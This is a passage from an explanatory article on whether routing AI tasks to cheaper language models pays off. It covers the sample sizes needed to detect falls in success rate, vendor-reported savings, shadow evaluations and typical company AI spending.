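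A lower token bill is easy to detect, but a small rise in failures is not. When the usual success rate is p, the number of tasks needed in each group to detect a fall of d is about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The fall that matters is the saving per task divided by the cost of a failure. With a success rate of 80% and a saving of 20 cents per task, this gives:

| Cost of a failure | Fall in success that cancels the saving | Tasks needed per group |
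| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | 10 points | 256 |
| $10 | 2 points | 6,400 |
| $20 | 1 point | 25,600 |

Expensive failures therefore make a router riskier and harder to test. A company that handles 5,000 tasks a month could finish testing the first case in a few days, but the last would take more than ten months with two groups. The router's vendor and the model companies would probably release several new versions in that time. For work like this, keeping the stronger model is safer unless an automatic check can catch most of the failures.

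None of the vendor results described here is reported as coming from randomly assigned live tasks, though LiteLLM has published two results from live use. The first is a reported saving of $12,249 over four months at a company with more than 450 users. A figure like this depends on an estimate of what the same requests would have cost on another model, and it doesn't show whether the answers got worse. The saving is less than $7 per user per month, so if users' time is worth $60 an hour, it would disappear if each user spent seven extra minutes a month dealing with weaker answers.

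The second was a shadow evaluation, which compares a router's answers to live requests with those of the model already in use. The router's answer matched or beat the existing model's in 88.1% of 143 cases and was worse in about 17. The margin of error is about five percentage points. Some of the 17 may reflect ordinary variation, because a judge comparing two answers from the same model will also sometimes prefer one. A company can measure this variation by including such pairs in the evaluation. A shadow evaluation is an inexpensive and safe first step. Because its answers never reach users, however, it can't measure how much time users would have lost to poor ones.

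For many companies, even a successful router would save too little to justify a large trial. The median business in Ramp's payment data spent $11.95 per employee per month on AI, which comes to about $1,200 a month for a firm with 100 employees. A 40% saving would be worth $478 a month, or about eight hours of work at $60 an hour. Such a firm would do better to spend an afternoon comparing two or three models on its most common tasks and choose one as the default.
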